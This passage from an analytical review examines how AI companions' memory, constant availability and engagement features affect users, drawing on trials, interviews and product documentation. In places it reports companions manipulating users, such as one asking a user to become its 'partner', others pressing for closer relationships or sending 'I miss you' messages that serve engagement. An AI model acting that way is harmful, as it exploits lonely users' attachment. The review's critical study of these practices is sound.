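*score = 0.35 × similarity + 0.30 × strength + 0.35 × importance*

where similarity compares the memory with the user's message, and strength depends on the memory's age, use, importance and emotional content. Nearly two-thirds of the weight therefore goes to things other than the current message. Suppose all three quantities run from 0 to 1 and the widower asks what time choir starts. A rehearsal note with similarity 0.9, strength 0.3 and importance 0.3 scores 0.51. Anna's death, with similarity 0.2, strength 0.9 and importance 1, scores 0.69 and ranks higher. The model still decides what to do with it, but the death is now in front of it when the question was about choir.

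Fang and colleagues compared ZifaMem with giving the model the entire raw history, using a benchmark built from real chatbot conversations and an AI judge to score the replies. Across four models, ZifaMem raised the average emotional intelligence score by 0.42 points on a five-point scale, or 11.4 percent. The score measured whether a single reply recognised and responded to the emotional context, not whether a companion stayed emotionally consistent over weeks.

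In a further comparison using one model, software that only retrieved passages of the original conversation followed users' preferred style of interaction 77 percent of the time, against 66 percent for ZifaMem. It also did better than Mem0, an existing memory system that scored within five percentage points of ZifaMem. The three systems' scores for emotional intelligence were too uncertain to rank. Fang and colleagues did not test ZifaMem without its emotional tags, so its improvement over raw history may come just from having an organised summary.

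Summaries also lose information. With very long histories, ZifaMem did worse than recent raw messages on questions about when things happened. With Google's Gemini, it made the model 10 percentage points worse at telling fiction from reality, because a summary can omit that a statement was part of a story. If a user writes a story in which his wife is a spy, the summary could record that as a fact about her.

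### What users can see, edit and delete

By November 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users inspect at least part of what the chatbots remember. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a background process called "dreaming", which picks out useful information from the user's chats. Users can read and correct a summary of this information, but OpenAI warns that the summary leaves things out. ChatGPT may also list sources under a reply, but the list may not include everything that shaped the reply.

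Claude instead keeps short files on separate topics and updates them during a conversation. Users can read, edit or delete each file, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Memory is on by default for individual users, but Claude does not save sensitive subjects such as health, religion, politics or gender identity unless the user turns on a separate setting. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, which announced the current design, says that with this setting on, the user sees a notice each time Claude saves something sensitive. Anthropic's list of sensitive subjects does not mention bereavement, so it is unclear whether Claude would save Anna's death by default. Claude does not save some items, including government ID numbers and immigration status, even if the user asks.

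Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reports that the new summary lists what Gemini remembers under headings such as relationships, work and interests. Users can edit or delete details and review earlier changes. Google officially offers the summary to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge found it working on a free account elsewhere. Gemini can also draw on Gmail, Google Photos and other Google apps if the user connects them.

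If the widower deletes the March conversation, a memory that ChatGPT or Claude saved from it can remain. To remove the information from ChatGPT, he has to delete the saved memory and the chat, and remove it from anywhere else it appears, such as a file or the summary. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Turning off ChatGPT's memory does not delete old chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if he turns it back on. In Claude, he can pause memory, which keeps the files but stops Claude from using or adding to them, or reset it, which permanently deletes them.

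Keeping information out of memory in the first place is simpler. Both services offer temporary chats that add nothing to memory, and Claude also lets users turn memory off for a single chat while keeping that chat in their history. But users have to choose before the conversation starts, and they do not always know then that they will confide something.

### Four ways memory goes wrong

For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. Many of their complaints were about information that a companion had forgotten, failed to update, attached to the wrong person or raised at a bad moment. The widower's companion could make any of these mistakes.

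The companion might ask whether Anna will join him for supper. The software may never have recorded her death, or it may have lost the record or failed to retrieve it. Namvarpour and colleagues note that users can experience a forgotten detail as a break in the relationship rather than a technical fault. Such lapses are becoming less common. By OpenAI's own measure, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9 percent in 2025 to 82.8 percent in 2026, according to Windows Report, so it still fails about one time in six.

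The companion might comfort the widower in June for having given up choir, even though he had returned to it a month earlier. One of Guo and colleagues' interviewees described a companion that still brought up a cold from weeks earlier. When another asked for an iced drink, the companion reminded them in the next turn to avoid cold drinks, because an old preference had overridden the new request. Woodward (2026) acknowledges in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google's announcement of the feature, that Gemini may struggle with changes in relationships, such as divorce.

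A chatbot can also attach information to the wrong person. If the widower asks for help with a condolence card to a neighbour, the chatbot might put details of Anna's death into it. One interviewee's chatbot inserted her academic details into documents about someone else. Another interviewee had to correct a romantic past that the chatbot had invented for a fictional character. Woodward gives a subtler example, in which a man goes to a golf course because he loves his son, and Gemini wrongly infers from hundreds of photos of him there that he loves golf.

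Finally, the widower might be cheerfully choosing a birthday present for his granddaughter when the companion asks how he is coping without Anna. The fact is correct, current and about him, but he does not want to think about it just then. One interviewee was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked if she was okay, because she had been low two days before. Another was role-playing a life-or-death scene when the character broke off to soothe a remembered fear of thunder.

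Better storage and retrieval would help an AI companion forget less, keep up with changes and avoid mixing people up. They would also give it more to bring up, but would not help it determine when to leave something unmentioned.

### When memory intrudes on unrelated conversations

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures how often memory makes a chatbot's answers worse. Its 1,700 test questions, written for 20 simulated users with long conversation histories, cover three kinds of over-personalisation. Irrelevance means bringing up personal details where they don't belong, such as mentioning cooking when a user who often talks about it asks how two web protocols differ. Sycophancy here includes accepting the user's factual errors and agreeing that an invented event took place. Repetition means giving similar answers to different questions because the chatbot draws on the same memory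 each time.

Hu and colleagues tested six models without memory and with each of four memory systems. Adding memory lowered scores in every case, by 26.2 to 61.1 percent. On questions unrelated to the user's history, GPT-4o-mini scored almost 100 out of 100 without memory, 78 with simple retrieval and 38 with MemU, a more elaborate system.

They attribute this to memory systems that returned something even when nothing stored was relevant, and to models that then gave more than twice as much attention to the retrieved memories as to the question, after allowing for length. Good recall did not prevent the problem. A system called MEMOS scored 78 on a separate recall test, against 49 for simple retrieval, but it did worse on over-personalisation, with 42 against 56.

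Five existing methods for filtering or condensing memories before the model replies had limited benefit. The more effective ones improved scores by up to 20 percent but reduced the model's ability to recall and use the memories it should by up to 8.5 percent. The gentler ones did not reduce recall but improved scores by at most 6.7 percent.

The size of the drop should be interpreted cautiously. A model without memory can hardly bring up irrelevant personal details, so its near-perfect score on those questions is not a realistic target for a companion that is supposed to remember. The questions were synthetic and stood alone, whereas a real user might forgive an odd remark in a long conversation. The models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also no longer current. But newer products still have the problem. Google warned users of over-personalisation when it launched Gemini's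 connected apps in January 2026, and MediaPost quotes a Google paper in which the model's over-reliance on a personal detail is called "tunnel vision".

### The Reconsider procedure

Guo and colleagues turned their interviews into a set of written instructions called Reconsider, published in October 2026. The instructions tell a model to treat everything in its memory as a candidate for use, and to use the smallest set of memories that lets it take the current message seriously. Using too little is also a failure. Interviewees liked it when a companion asked whether a batch of jasmine had dried yet, and were frustrated when it ignored things they had deliberately told it.

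The model puts each memory through five checks in order. Suppose the widower writes, "It's my granddaughter's birthday on Saturday. What should I bake?"

| Check | What the model must ask | In the widower's case |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whose information is this, how old is it, and is it still true? | He has returned to choir, so the old note about leaving is out. |
| Boundary and permission | May the chatbot use this now? | If he has asked it not to bring up Anna's clothes, hints are out too. |
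| Marginal value | Would the reply be worse without it? | Yes, if the granddaughter has a nut allergy. |
| Present justification | Why is this the right moment? | A question about cake is no reason to ask about his grief. |
| Scope | What does the memory really support? | A few bad evenings do not make him a withdrawn person. |

A chatbot should use a memory only if it passes every check. Because he asked the chatbot to leave Anna's clothes alone, it should not bring them up, even if the topic might be useful.

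The chatbot then chooses one of four ways to handle each memory. It ignores the note about choir. It uses the nut allergy implicitly, by suggesting only cakes without nuts and not mentioning the allergy. If he asks what Anna used to bake, it answers explicitly, because he is asking for the memory. If it has one of her recipes but he once told it to check before bringing up anything of hers, it asks first. The question has to be easy to decline and must not reveal what the chatbot remembers, so it might ask whether he would like a family recipe or something new.

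To test Reconsider, Guo and colleagues wrote 80 scenarios based on what the eight interviewees described. Five models answered each scenario twice, once with the full procedure and once with a few brief rules, such as not inventing history. That gave 400 pairs of replies. Two AI judges, GPT-6 Pro and Fable 5.1, chose the better reply in each pair or declared a tie. The replies were not labeled to show which set of instructions had produced them.

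GPT-6 Pro chose Reconsider in 36.5 percent of pairs and the brief rules in 21.3 percent, a margin of about 15 percentage points. Fable 5.1 chose Reconsider in 50.8 percent and the brief rules in 28.0 percent, a margin of about 23 points. The benefit was clearest for replies from DeepSeek and Gemini. The results for GPT and Claude were too uncertain to show a benefit.

The Reconsider procedure improved DeepSeek's reply in one scenario. A user who had slept badly and worried about failing an exam said it had gone well and asked how to celebrate. With the brief rules, DeepSeek suggested putting aside the sleeplessness and the fear of failing, which brought both back into the conversation. With Reconsider, it congratulated the user, mentioned recent tension only in general terms and suggested a meal, a film or a walk.

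The procedure can also make a chatbot too cautious. Another user, who had been stressed about a delayed project and a lease renewal, wrote that "that thing" was keeping them awake. Grok asked which of the two they meant when it had the brief rules, but with Reconsider it said it could not guess and left the user to explain. Both judges preferred the first reply.

The margins probably overstate the value of the memory rules, because the Reconsider prompt also contains general advice on conversation. Guo and colleagues ran a further comparison in which both versions had that advice and only one had the memory rules. The margins shrank to 5.6 and 7.5 points across the two models tested. For DeepSeek, they fell from 41 and 35 points in the main test to 10 and 9. Much of DeepSeek's improvement therefore seems to have come from the general advice.

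The judges' preferences also may not match users'. When both judges picked a winner, they picked the same one only 68 percent of the time. In a separate rating task, each gave relatively higher ratings to models from its own company. The procedure and the scenarios also came from the same interviews, so the test favours problems that Reconsider was designed to solve. Guo and colleagues plan to have experienced companion users rate the same pairs, but have not yet reported results from users.

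Reconsider's rules are also technically limited because they are instructions to a model that can still read everything in its context, including memories it should ignore. A user who wants a guarantee that a memory won't be used needs separate software that removes that memory before it reaches the model.

### Design choices and the evidence for them

Companies and researchers have proposed or adopted several more specific rules, one of which is to make memory opt-in. Claude does this for sensitive subjects and Gemini does it for connected apps, but Claude's ordinary memory is on until the user turns it off. Opt-in memory lets people decide first, but it may do little to prevent harmful dependency, because a lonely user who wants a companion to know everything about them will probably say yes. Anthropic and Google announced these defaults without reporting how they affect users' attachment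 or well-being.

A chatbot could also have separate permissions for keeping a fact, using it and mentioning it. The widower might well want the companion to know that Anna is dead, so that it never suggests dinner for two, without wanting to discuss her death. ChatGPT partly offers this through a "Don't mention this again" option, which makes future references less likely but leaves the original source in place. OpenAI says users can also tell ChatGPT not to use the information at all, but it treats the two requests together, so a user cannot clearly ask ChatGPT to use a fact without mentioning it.

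Guo and colleagues' interviewees wanted different kinds of control over a companion's memory. One wanted it to ask before using a memory, while others stressed being able to inspect, correct or delete what it had stored. None objected to being asked, but constant questions would be tiresome, and asking about a painful subject reminds the user of it. Reconsider includes separate permissions, and AI judges have rated it above simpler instructions, but Guo and colleagues did not test the permissions apart from its other rules.

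Expiry dates would deal with some outdated memories. One interviewee did not want a passing mood stored at all, but said a week was enough if the companion had to remember it. Google already deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, though users can choose 3 or 36 months. Some organisations that use Claude set a retention period, and Anthropic deletes any memory that nobody has updated within it. A better rule would depend on the kind of fact. Anna's death is permanent, but the widower's inability to sort her clothes may last only a few months. MemoryBank's formula cannot make that distinction, because it is based only on time and use.

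A designer could also let a companion remember tasks but not feelings. It would keep the time of choir practice and forget that the widower cried on the way there. Claude's default is related but sorts by subject, so it would leave out a medical appointment even though that is a task. Many facts involve both a task and a feeling, such as a plan to scatter Anna's ashes in August. ZifaMem, by contrast, gives emotional moments priority. Fang and colleagues left for future work a comparison with a version that had no emotional tags, which would show what a companion loses by forgetting feelings. A trial with users would still be needed to show whether forgetting feelings reduces dependency.

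Deleting a chatbot's memories can be emotionally difficult as well as technically awkward. Namvarpour and colleagues call for memory that users control, and for both emotional and technical support for users who want to leave. A user who feels responsible for a companion may feel that asking it to forget something hurts it, especially if it replies that it is sad. Deleting memories through a plain settings page avoids that conversation. A pause option helps people who are not ready to erase everything, and an export lets them keep a copy first. Claude offers all three as general account controls, not as a tested remedy for guilt. A company could test them by asking users who had decided to delete the chatbot's memories whether they did, and how they felt a week later.

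## Whether being remembered makes users more attached

It seems obvious that people would grow more attached to a chatbot that remembers them than to one that doesn't. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that regulators cap cross-session memory in emotionally supportive conversations, because such memory "builds relational familiarity and accelerates attachment". The paper does not specify how tight the cap should be. Under a strict cap, the widower's companion could comfort him about Anna tonight but would have no record of the conversation tomorrow.

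The proposal is part of a broader argument about people who start confiding in an AI while using it for an ordinary task, such as writing a tense email. Shi and colleagues argue that each good experience makes these people more willing to confide in an AI next time and less willing to confide in a person, an effect they call path dependence. Their main evidence is a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3 percent, and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6 percent. Among those who could discuss anything, the preference for a human fell by 5.4 percent and the preference for an AI rose by 9.5 percent, even though only about a tenth of their conversations were emotional support, according to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026).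 Preferences hardly changed among people assigned non-personal topics.

These results suggest that everyday conversation can change where people look for support. They do not show that memory is responsible, because the trial varied the topic and mode of conversation, not what ChatGPT remembered. For the claim that remembering users increases attachment, Shi and colleagues cite a book by Sherry Turkle and a study of people's attachment to gendered technology, neither of which is an experiment on memory. Two other trials did vary memory, and it made little difference to how close people felt to the chatbot or how much they liked it.

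### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran the more direct test in *Tailored to you*. They randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots and had them ask it for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each day had a set topic, such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed all five sessions and passed at least one attention check.

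The control chatbot kept nothing between sessions. The memory chatbot received a summary of what the person had said on earlier days, updated after each session. The survey chatbot received the same profile every day, based on a questionnaire about the person's personality, values, hobbies and recent life events. Including the survey chatbot makes it possible to separate being remembered from being known, since a chatbot can have a lot of information about someone without any shared history.

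After each session, participants chose which of seven pictures of two circles best showed their relationship with the chatbot, with more overlap meaning a closer relationship. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a session in every group, or roughly 0.6 points over the five days. Average closeness was 4.18 with memory, 4.22 with the survey profile and 4.16 in the control group, which had neither. The memory and control groups differed by 0.03 standard deviations (*d* = 0.03), and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small.

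The published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.23 to +0.28 points, so memory could still have added up to half as much closeness as five days of conversation did. The memory group rated the chatbot as more personalised than the control group did, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, so the lack of a clear effect on closeness was not because people failed to notice the personalisation.

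Akbulut and colleagues preregistered five questions before they had the results, and they corrected for the number of tests. Their other analyses were exploratory and uncorrected, and there were so many that a few would probably look significant by chance.

| Outcome | Memory compared with control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | No difference | Preregistered |
| Accepting impossible suggestions | No difference | Preregistered |
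| Disclosure, as rated by participants | No difference | Preregistered |
| Comfort asking a chatbot or people for advice | No difference | Preregistered |
| Regret about sharing information | No difference | Preregistered |
| Disclosures counted in transcripts | Rose faster with memory | Exploratory |
| Accepting plausible suggestions | More with memory | Exploratory |
| Thinking it acceptable to seek advice or care from chatbots | Less with memory | Exploratory |
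| Finding the chatbot competent, useful, likeable or creepy | No difference | Exploratory |

The suggestions in the table come from a task in which participants listed uses for a paperclip. An AI assistant offered 20 ideas, half of them impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. Accepting an impossible idea counted as over-reliance.

The best evidence that memory changed behaviour is an AI rater's count of the feelings, opinions, experiences and facts that participants revealed about themselves in the transcripts. The count rose by about 0.16 a session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group. The extra disclosures were mainly opinions and personal experiences. However, a preference for red wine counted as much as a painful confession, and the memory group did not rate their conversations as deeper or more intimate. Averaged over all five sessions, the difference in counts between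 the groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

Before and after the study, participants also rated how comfortable they would be asking various people for personal advice. Comfort with asking friends and experts such as therapists fell in the memory and control groups but held steady in the survey group. By the end, the survey group was more comfortable asking experts than the control group was, by roughly a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The difference for friends was not statistically significant.

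Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with memory replaces a human adviser more easily because it resembles one, whereas a chatbot working from a questionnaire is recognisably a machine. This does not explain why comfort fell just as much in the control group, whose chatbot remembered nothing. The trial also had no group that used no chatbot, so the fall might have come from spending five days thinking about strained relationships.

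The trial tested discreet personalisation more than the experience of a companion that openly remembers, which limits how far the closeness result applies. The memory chatbot's instructions were to personalise subtly, to open each session without mentioning the past and not to reveal that it had a summary. It could take a user's difficult sister into account when giving advice, but it would not have opened a session by asking how Sunday lunch with her had gone.

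Google also offers a chatbot with memory, so it has an interest in finding memory harmless. But the study was preregistered, which left less room to choose favourable analyses, and an earlier trial by researchers at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute points to the same conclusion.

### Four weeks with and without memory

In that earlier trial, Kirk and colleagues steered a model to be warmer or colder. They also gave 999 people a model with memory and 997 one without. After each conversation, GPT-4o summarised facts about the user, their preferences and emotions, the advice they had received and anything the model had said about itself. The steered model received these summaries, with instructions to use them.

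When the researchers asked participants whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, the average answer was 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. But they did not find the model with memory more likeable, engaging or helpful. Memory also had no measurable effect on their emotional or social health by the end of the month.

The trial measured four signs of attachment every week: separation distress, feeling understood, comfort in sharing personal thoughts, and reliance, which meant acting on the AI's advice or wishing to discuss problems with it between sessions. Kirk and colleagues chart the effects of memory on all four but do not give figures in the text. They write that memory "improved some markers of relational health but mostly had null effects". In one version of the paper, they add that the improvement came over time. Warmth, by contrast, increased all four signs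 by 2 to 10 points out of 100.

Memory did slightly change what people thought the AI was. The table compares memory's effects, in points out of 100, with those of the other two factors the trial varied.

| | Warm rather than cold model | Emotional rather than policy topics | Memory rather than none |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more like a friend than a tool | +14.48 | +5.72 | +2.98 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.01 | +5.42 | +4.53 |

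These shifts could matter if they are early steps towards attachment. Hwang and colleagues' survey gives some reason to doubt that the second shift is such a step, because believing that a chatbot had feelings did not consistently predict attachment.

Warmth also made models without memory seem more personalised. Among participants whose model had no memory, those with a warm model rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a cold model rated theirs. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this illusion may explain why real memory added so little. If so, limiting a warm chatbot's memory would leave users with much of the impression of being known. The illusion is only a partial explanation, because real memory raised people's sense that the AI remembered them by 50 points without making them like it more.

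The figures for memory are averages across warm and cold models. A cold, formal model that recalls a user's divorce may still seem impersonal, but companion apps combine memory with warmth, so the averages may not reflect memory's effect in those apps.

### Why users say memory matters

People who use companions by choice often describe memory as central to the relationship. One of Guo and colleagues' interviewees said of a character that remembered things unprompted, "It feels like he is a real person". Another described a role-play character who silently put her hand in his pocket, repeating a gesture from earlier in their story. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a woman said her companion would suddenly mention a small detail she had told him days or longer before, which made her feel that he really cared about her.

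These accounts are good evidence of what being remembered feels like, but weaker evidence that memory causes attachment, because users can't say how they would have felt about the same companion without it. A companion suddenly mentioning something from the past is also easier to recall in an interview than months of steady friendliness. The companions in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* did other things that could have had the same effect, such as claiming to know the user deeply and pressing for a closer relationship. In one exchange that didn't require a long memory, a companion wrote an essay for a user and thanked its "human partner" at the end. When she asked what it meant, it asked whether she would be willing to be its partner, and she said yes.

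The interviews and trials also concern different uses of memory. Akbulut and colleagues set a new topic each day, and Kirk and colleagues' participants chose from a menu, so a chatbot without memory could still hold a sensible conversation. Forgetting would damage a months-long romance or adventure far more. Memory may therefore add little to daily advice but a great deal to a long shared story, though no trial has tested its effect on such stories.

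The two kinds of evidence agree better on disclosure. Interviewees in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) linked a companion's ongoing memory and presence to telling it more over time. This fits the faster rise in disclosures in Akbulut and colleagues' transcripts, although that result was exploratory. Some interviewees also deleted particular conversations to control what the companion knew about them.

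However, memory does not always make people write more. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed users of PAIR, a companion agent with cross-session memory, for 14 days. Their opening accounts of what was on their minds became about 3 percent shorter each day, perhaps because they had less to explain. They used PAIR about as often throughout, and its average helpfulness rating rose slightly, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. Ratings and interviews suggested that memory made the support feel more personal, but the paper attributes continued use to users' growing familiarity with how PAIR responded.

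### What the trials leave open

Both trials were short compared with the relationships that cause concern. In Akbulut and colleagues' data, closeness grew 0.03 points a session faster with memory than without. This small difference was well within the range of chance, but if it were real and lasted, it could add up over a year of nightly conversations. It might equally disappear as people got used to being remembered.

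Researchers also chose the chatbot that participants used. Hwang and colleagues found that the chain of beliefs and behaviour leading to attachment was weaker for the plain chatbot they supplied than for the companions people already had. Their study did not vary memory, but it suggests that a trial with an assigned chatbot could understate the effects of one that people choose themselves.

Some companion software also remembers more than the trials' chatbots did. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of how such software is set up, describes a companion called Miru that records the user's emotional triggers, its impressions of the user and how the relationship has developed. Another system, pulse, prompts its model to revise any record that has stayed the same for 30 days, which is longer than either trial lasted. Akbulut and colleagues told their model not to speculate about users beyond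 the information it had, so their results do not cover a companion that draws its own conclusions about someone and acts on them.

An average can also hide a serious effect on a few people. If memory raised closeness by a full point in one user in twenty and did nothing for the rest, the average would rise by only 0.05 points, far too little for Akbulut and colleagues' trial to detect. The people most likely to be affected, such as recently bereaved people who talk to nobody else, may be rare in a sample of paid volunteers.

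Perhaps the most important gap is that neither trial took memory away from people who had grown used to it, or offered them a rival chatbot to see who would switch. Memory might make a companion harder to replace even if it doesn't make it more pleasant or make users feel closer to it, and being irreplaceable is central to Ainsworth's definition of attachment. The widower could find another warm chatbot in minutes, but he would have to tell it about Anna, the choir and everything else again.

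Science Focus' *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* describes Vera, whose AI partner, Teddy, has no continuous memory, so she uploads summaries of their relationship each time they talk. Her attachment evidently didn't require automatic memory, but she cares enough about their history to supply it herself. After an update, she briefly lost the Teddy she knew. She presumably still had the summaries, so a record of their past was not enough to bring him back.

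Vera's routine also shows how easily users could get around a cap on memory. The cap would be hard to apply anyway. Shi and colleagues themselves argue that emotional support often arises in the middle of an ordinary task, so software would have to detect when help with an email became comfort, then decide which parts of the conversation to forget. Forgetting the wrong part could hurt users, as it would if the widower's companion forgot that Anna had died.

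The evidence so far does not justify capping memory to prevent attachment. Warmth has a larger and better-established effect, so limiting a chatbot's displays of affection would be a more promising first step. Privacy is a stronger reason to limit memory, because there are signs that people reveal more to a chatbot that remembers them. A regulator could still reasonably want to know whether memory increases attachment before companion chatbots hold years of personal information. A company could answer much of that question by asking existing users to volunteer for six months with either full or capped memory, keeping all records so that it could restore them afterwards. It would need to measure how close users felt to the chatbot and whether those with capped memory found it easier to cut down or leave.

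## Constant availability, time spent and leaving a conversation

A chatbot can respond at any hour, even if it remembers nothing from past conversations. No human attachment figure can always be available, because parents sleep, partners go to work and friends tire of hearing about the same problem. A pet may always be there, but it can't discuss the problem. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, add that a chatbot can't get bored and that its help doesn't oblige the user to give anything back.

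Attachment theory gives a reason to expect constant availability to help people. A companion that always answers might serve as a secure base and give the widower the confidence to go back to choir. But constant availability could just as plausibly harm people, who seek company partly because they need comfort and learn to calm themselves partly because comfort is sometimes out of reach. A chatbot that comforts them immediately removes a reason to do either.

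*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) quotes one Character.AI user who found that talking to chatbots eased loneliness and made each day easier to get through, and another who said that relying on them too much led to avoiding real connections. A reviewer quoted in *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps* liked being able to check in 20 times a day without overburdening friends or family. This might protect the reviewer's friendships, but it might also mean that the friends don't know anything is wrong.

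In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas reviews experiments with mixed results. In a six-week study, college students with a wellness companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without one. In De Freitas's own experiments, a companion eased loneliness about as much as a human stranger did. Over a week, each day's conversation brought relief, but the relief did not build up, which gives people a reason to come back every day. In another study, texting a companion daily reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned human peer, although participants had briefly met the peer in person.

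Constant attention may also be less attractive than it sounds. Smith and colleagues argue that people value being chosen by someone who could have chosen otherwise. In an experiment they describe, people talked to Replika or a human for 20 minutes. The Replika conversations were the most positive in tone, but people liked the human partners more. In a two-week study, new Replika users spent about 20 minutes using it on the first day and about 10 minutes a day from the third day on.

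### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Shi and colleagues' figures on whom people prefer to confide in come from a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial's main results. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o at the time.

The researchers randomly assigned the 981 participants to nine combinations of format and topic. The format was text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. Some participants could talk about anything, some received a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, and the rest received a daily non-personal prompt, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

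Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence (distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it) and problematic use (compulsive use that causes harm). The table gives the regression coefficients for each outcome at the end of the month, adjusted for each person's starting level. A minus sign means less of the outcome, and a dash means no clear difference.

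| | Neutral voice rather than text | Engaging voice rather than text | Personal rather than open topics | More time per day (not randomised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |
| Socialising with people | – | – | – | −0.05 |

The first three columns compare randomly assigned groups, and the differences are small for scales four or five points long. They are also not purely experimental results, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for how long people talked each day, which the format itself affected. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, and those with text for 4.4. If longer conversations make people more dependent, the adjustment hides part of the harm a voice could do by keeping them talking. The table therefore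 compares voice and text users who talk for the same amount of time, which is not quite the effect of giving someone a voice.

The last column shows only a correlation. People who chose to talk longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than others who had started with similar scores. Long conversations may have caused this, but so may events during the month. For example, a woman whose closest friend moved away in the second week would have become lonelier, seen fewer people and talked to ChatGPT more, and comparing her with people who had similar starting scores could not correct for that.

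Across all nine groups, loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socialising. Every participant used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues cannot separate the chatbot's effects from those of holidays or the season. The trial also provides little evidence about very heavy use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28, whereas 19 Replika users in a survey that Smith and colleagues cite averaged two to three hours.

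The trial assigned topics at random, so the shift from human towards AI support among people given personal topics is stronger evidence of causation than the correlation with time. However, Shi and colleagues caution that people's stated preferences may not match their behaviour.

The shift in preference is compatible with the table, in which people assigned personal topics were slightly less dependent than those who could discuss anything. The two results measure different things, since someone can decide that ChatGPT is a good place to take a problem without missing it when it is gone. The shift is a warning about substitution, not evidence that people had trouble stopping. People who confide in friends less often may have weaker friendships when they need them.

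### Features that bring users back

Companies have commercial reasons to keep people talking. According to Smith and colleagues, Microsoft judged its companion XiaoIce by the number of conversational turns per session, which rose from 5 in the first version to 23 in the sixth.

Some companions also message users first. An interviewee in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* suspected that her companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat. She still came to feel that his sense of time depended almost entirely on their conversations, and reasoned that an emotionally invested companion might be more afraid of being ignored. Leaving a message unanswered can therefore feel like neglecting the companion, even to a user who suspects the message serves a business purpose.

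Users can also come to count on these messages. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was disappointed that they had stopped and told a companion, "I used to receive messages, gifts, flowers, and poems from you". A company that sends new users affectionate messages and later sends fewer may produce the inconsistent attention that De Freitas expects will make attached users anxious.

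A chatbot can message users first without harming them. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* describes PITCH, an agent that started a planning conversation each morning and a reflective one each evening. Its users accepted some suggestions, negotiated over others and resisted the rest. Check-ins at times the user has chosen support the user's own plans, but an "I miss you" message at a random hour mostly serves the company. A sensible rule would let users set the times, stop the messages after one goes unanswered and bar the chatbot from claiming to be lonely.

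Notifications make unprompted messages harder to avoid because they appear while the user is doing something else. A notification that names the companion and quotes its message resembles a text from a friend, and ignoring it can feel rude. Notifications that are off by default and say only that a message is waiting would put less pressure on the user to reply.

A streak counts how many days in a row someone has used an app and resets to zero after a missed day. It gives people a reason to open the app even when they have nothing to say, and the longer it runs, the more they lose by skipping a day. In a companion app, people may also come to see the count as a sign of loyalty. Streaks are not always a sign of harm. Wordle, one of the games that Guingrich and Graziano's participants kept playing long after the trial, also displays one.

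A voice may make a chatbot sound more human without making the conversation more intimate. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people disclosed more about themselves in text than in either voice format, perhaps because they could type in public without being overheard. An AI classifier rated 47 percent of the text chatbot's messages as empathetic, compared with 43 percent for the engaging voice and 29 percent for the neutral one.

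However, voice lost its advantages among people who talked longer each day. At high daily use, people with the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than people with text. The researchers suggest that a chatbot can also do harm by failing to respond to a clear need for support. Since people chose how long to talk, the heavy users may already have differed from the others, so this pattern does not justify banning voices or making them warmer.

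### Limits, break reminders and "I am not human"

One mental health professional who tried Replika for *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* said, "I could have spent all night on it". *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a review of 27 studies, cites research on Replika users who gave up sleep, meals and human contact to keep chatting. The obvious remedies are a usage limit, which ends the conversation, and a break reminder, which suggests stopping.

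Break reminders usually depend on how long someone has been chatting, which may be the wrong thing to measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) asked young adults how dependent they felt on chatbots and compared their answers with four measures of use. The more and less dependent groups differed in how often they used chatbots and how much their use had changed, but not in the length of a typical session or the time since they first used one. These are self-reports about chatbots in general, but they point to a practical problem with timing sessions. A person who opens an app 30 times a day for five minutes each time spends two and a half hours on it and never sees a reminder set for one hour of continuous use.

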